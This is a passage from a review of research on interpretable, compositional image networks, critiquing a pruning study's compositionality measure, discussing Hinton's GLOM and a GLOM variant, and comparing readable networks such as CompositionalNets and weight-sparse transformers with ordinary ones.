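Their measure of compositionality is the weakest part of the study. They changed each remaining weight by a fixed amount, redrew the picture, and had a model that takes images and text judge it. The score is the share of weights that pass. According to the main text, a weight passes if the picture still shows the same object. But under the prompt in the appendix, the model judges whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way, which is nearly the opposite question. If the main text is right, a weight that does almost nothing passes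 easily. Neither question directly tests whether the network assembles the skull from parts.

Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three pictures. The new method scored at least 0.05 on the skull and at least 0.07 on the other two, and it scored higher with optimisers that fitted the pictures more closely. The images of the units are better evidence than these scores, though judging the images is subjective.

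The results were weaker on harder images. Objects were only partly separate in a scene with a red cube and a yellow sphere, and both the redrawn image and the internal structure were worse for natural scenes with varied backgrounds. When one network had to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, the compositional structure disappeared. This is discouraging for image classifiers, which handle far more than three pictures. The researchers did not test convolutional networks.

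Their theory does not explain the narrow range convincingly. They argue that, at the right width and depth, training has to find a compositional solution because essentially no other kind fits. Yet in their own table, about 0.26% of the solutions at that size are compositional for a task with three parts. A small experiment with networks that learned to add up three stripe patterns supports part of the idea, since units specialised most often when each layer had six units, and less often in wider layers.

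### A different tree for each image

Parts and their positions vary from image to image. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, asks how a network with fixed weights could produce a different part hierarchy for each one. A computer program can create a new node for every wheel it finds, but a network can't add new units while it processes an image.

Hinton's earlier answer was capsules, groups of units reserved for each type of part in each region. This requires deciding whether a car's headlight and an eye are the same type. If they share a capsule, it is unclear whether the part belongs to a car or a face, but separate capsules prevent the network from using what the two parts have in common. Capsules worked on small datasets but did not scale well.

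Hinton proposed an imaginary system called GLOM. Every position in the image has a separate list of numbers, or vector, for each level of the hierarchy. A position on a nostril might have one vector for the nostril, one for the nose, one for the face and one for the person. All positions on the same face should end up with the same face vector, forming what he calls an island. The islands at different levels make up the tree of parts and wholes.

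The system forms them by repeatedly replacing each vector with a weighted average of its previous value, similar vectors nearby, and predictions from the levels below and above. Two cars parked bumper to bumper could have different car vectors, because the vectors include position and orientation. Each wheel would share its own car's vector, which would show which car the wheel belongs to. An ordinary wheel channel lacks this information.

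Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, built a variant of GLOM and showed its output for a face. One network uses vectors for the parts to predict the whole, and another turns vectors for the whole back into parts. The two run repeatedly until their outputs largely agree. A pixel's labels at successive levels then show what it belongs to, such as the upper lip, the mouth, the middle of the face and finally the face.

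The boundaries of these areas differ between images, but the tree of names is always the same. Modi and Rawat chose the tree in advance and trained a separate classifier for each of its five levels. A pixel labelled "upper lip" always has the same four other labels, so an ordinary network that labels the 11 finest areas could produce the same tree with a lookup table. The example therefore shows that the network can parse an image into a given hierarchy, but not that it can discover one.

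They leave quantitative results for a later paper. They report that the two networks can reach agreement even when the vectors are random, so agreement alone is weak evidence of a good grouping. The weights aren't easier to interpret, because the rule that a nose belongs above a mouth is spread over several layers of the networks that connect the levels.

| Approach | Parts with names | Few connections | Parse of one image | Main cost or limit |
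|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with object masks | No | No | No | Needs outlines of objects |
| CompositionalNets | Many of the clusters | No, but the final layer's numbers have defined roles | Viewpoint and hidden areas | Tested on vehicles |
| Units tied to parts | Yes, in one layer | No | No | Up to 2.2 percentage points of accuracy in the main tests |
| Pruned drawing networks | Some | Yes | No | One picture per network |
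| GLOM variant | Yes, from labels | No | Yes, with a fixed tree | No accuracy figures yet |

### What a readable network says about an ordinary one

If a readable network is as accurate as an ordinary one, the task doesn't require an unreadable solution, but the ordinary network may still solve it differently. Accuracy alone would support two incompatible accounts of the same ordinary network. BagNets come fairly close to ordinary accuracy on ImageNet without using the arrangement of large parts, while CompositionalNets match VGG-16 on vehicles by using a map of where parts belong.

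VGG-16 and the CompositionalNet are almost equally accurate on fully visible vehicles, but when 60–80% of the vehicle is hidden, VGG-16 scores 63.0% and the CompositionalNet scores 86.3%. The map of parts is therefore a poor description of how VGG-16's own final layers make decisions. However, Kortylewski and colleagues first computed the clusters from VGG-16's ordinary features, so those features do contain information about parts, even if the original classifier uses it differently.

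The networks of Shen and colleagues also started from the weights of trained ordinary networks. One could measure how much each unit changed before it responded to a single part. A small change would suggest that the unit nearly represented the part already, while a large one would suggest that the new loss created that representation.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* connects a sparse language model more closely to an existing ordinary one by training it with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two at each layer. Any mixture of sparse and ordinary layers had to predict text well, so the two models had to correspond at every layer as well as in their final outputs. In an image classifier, a bridge could show which combination of the original units corresponds to a wheel unit in the sparse copy. The sparse copy could still compute its wheel response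 from different parts, as the two square detectors did with corners and sides, but a match at every layer would limit such differences.
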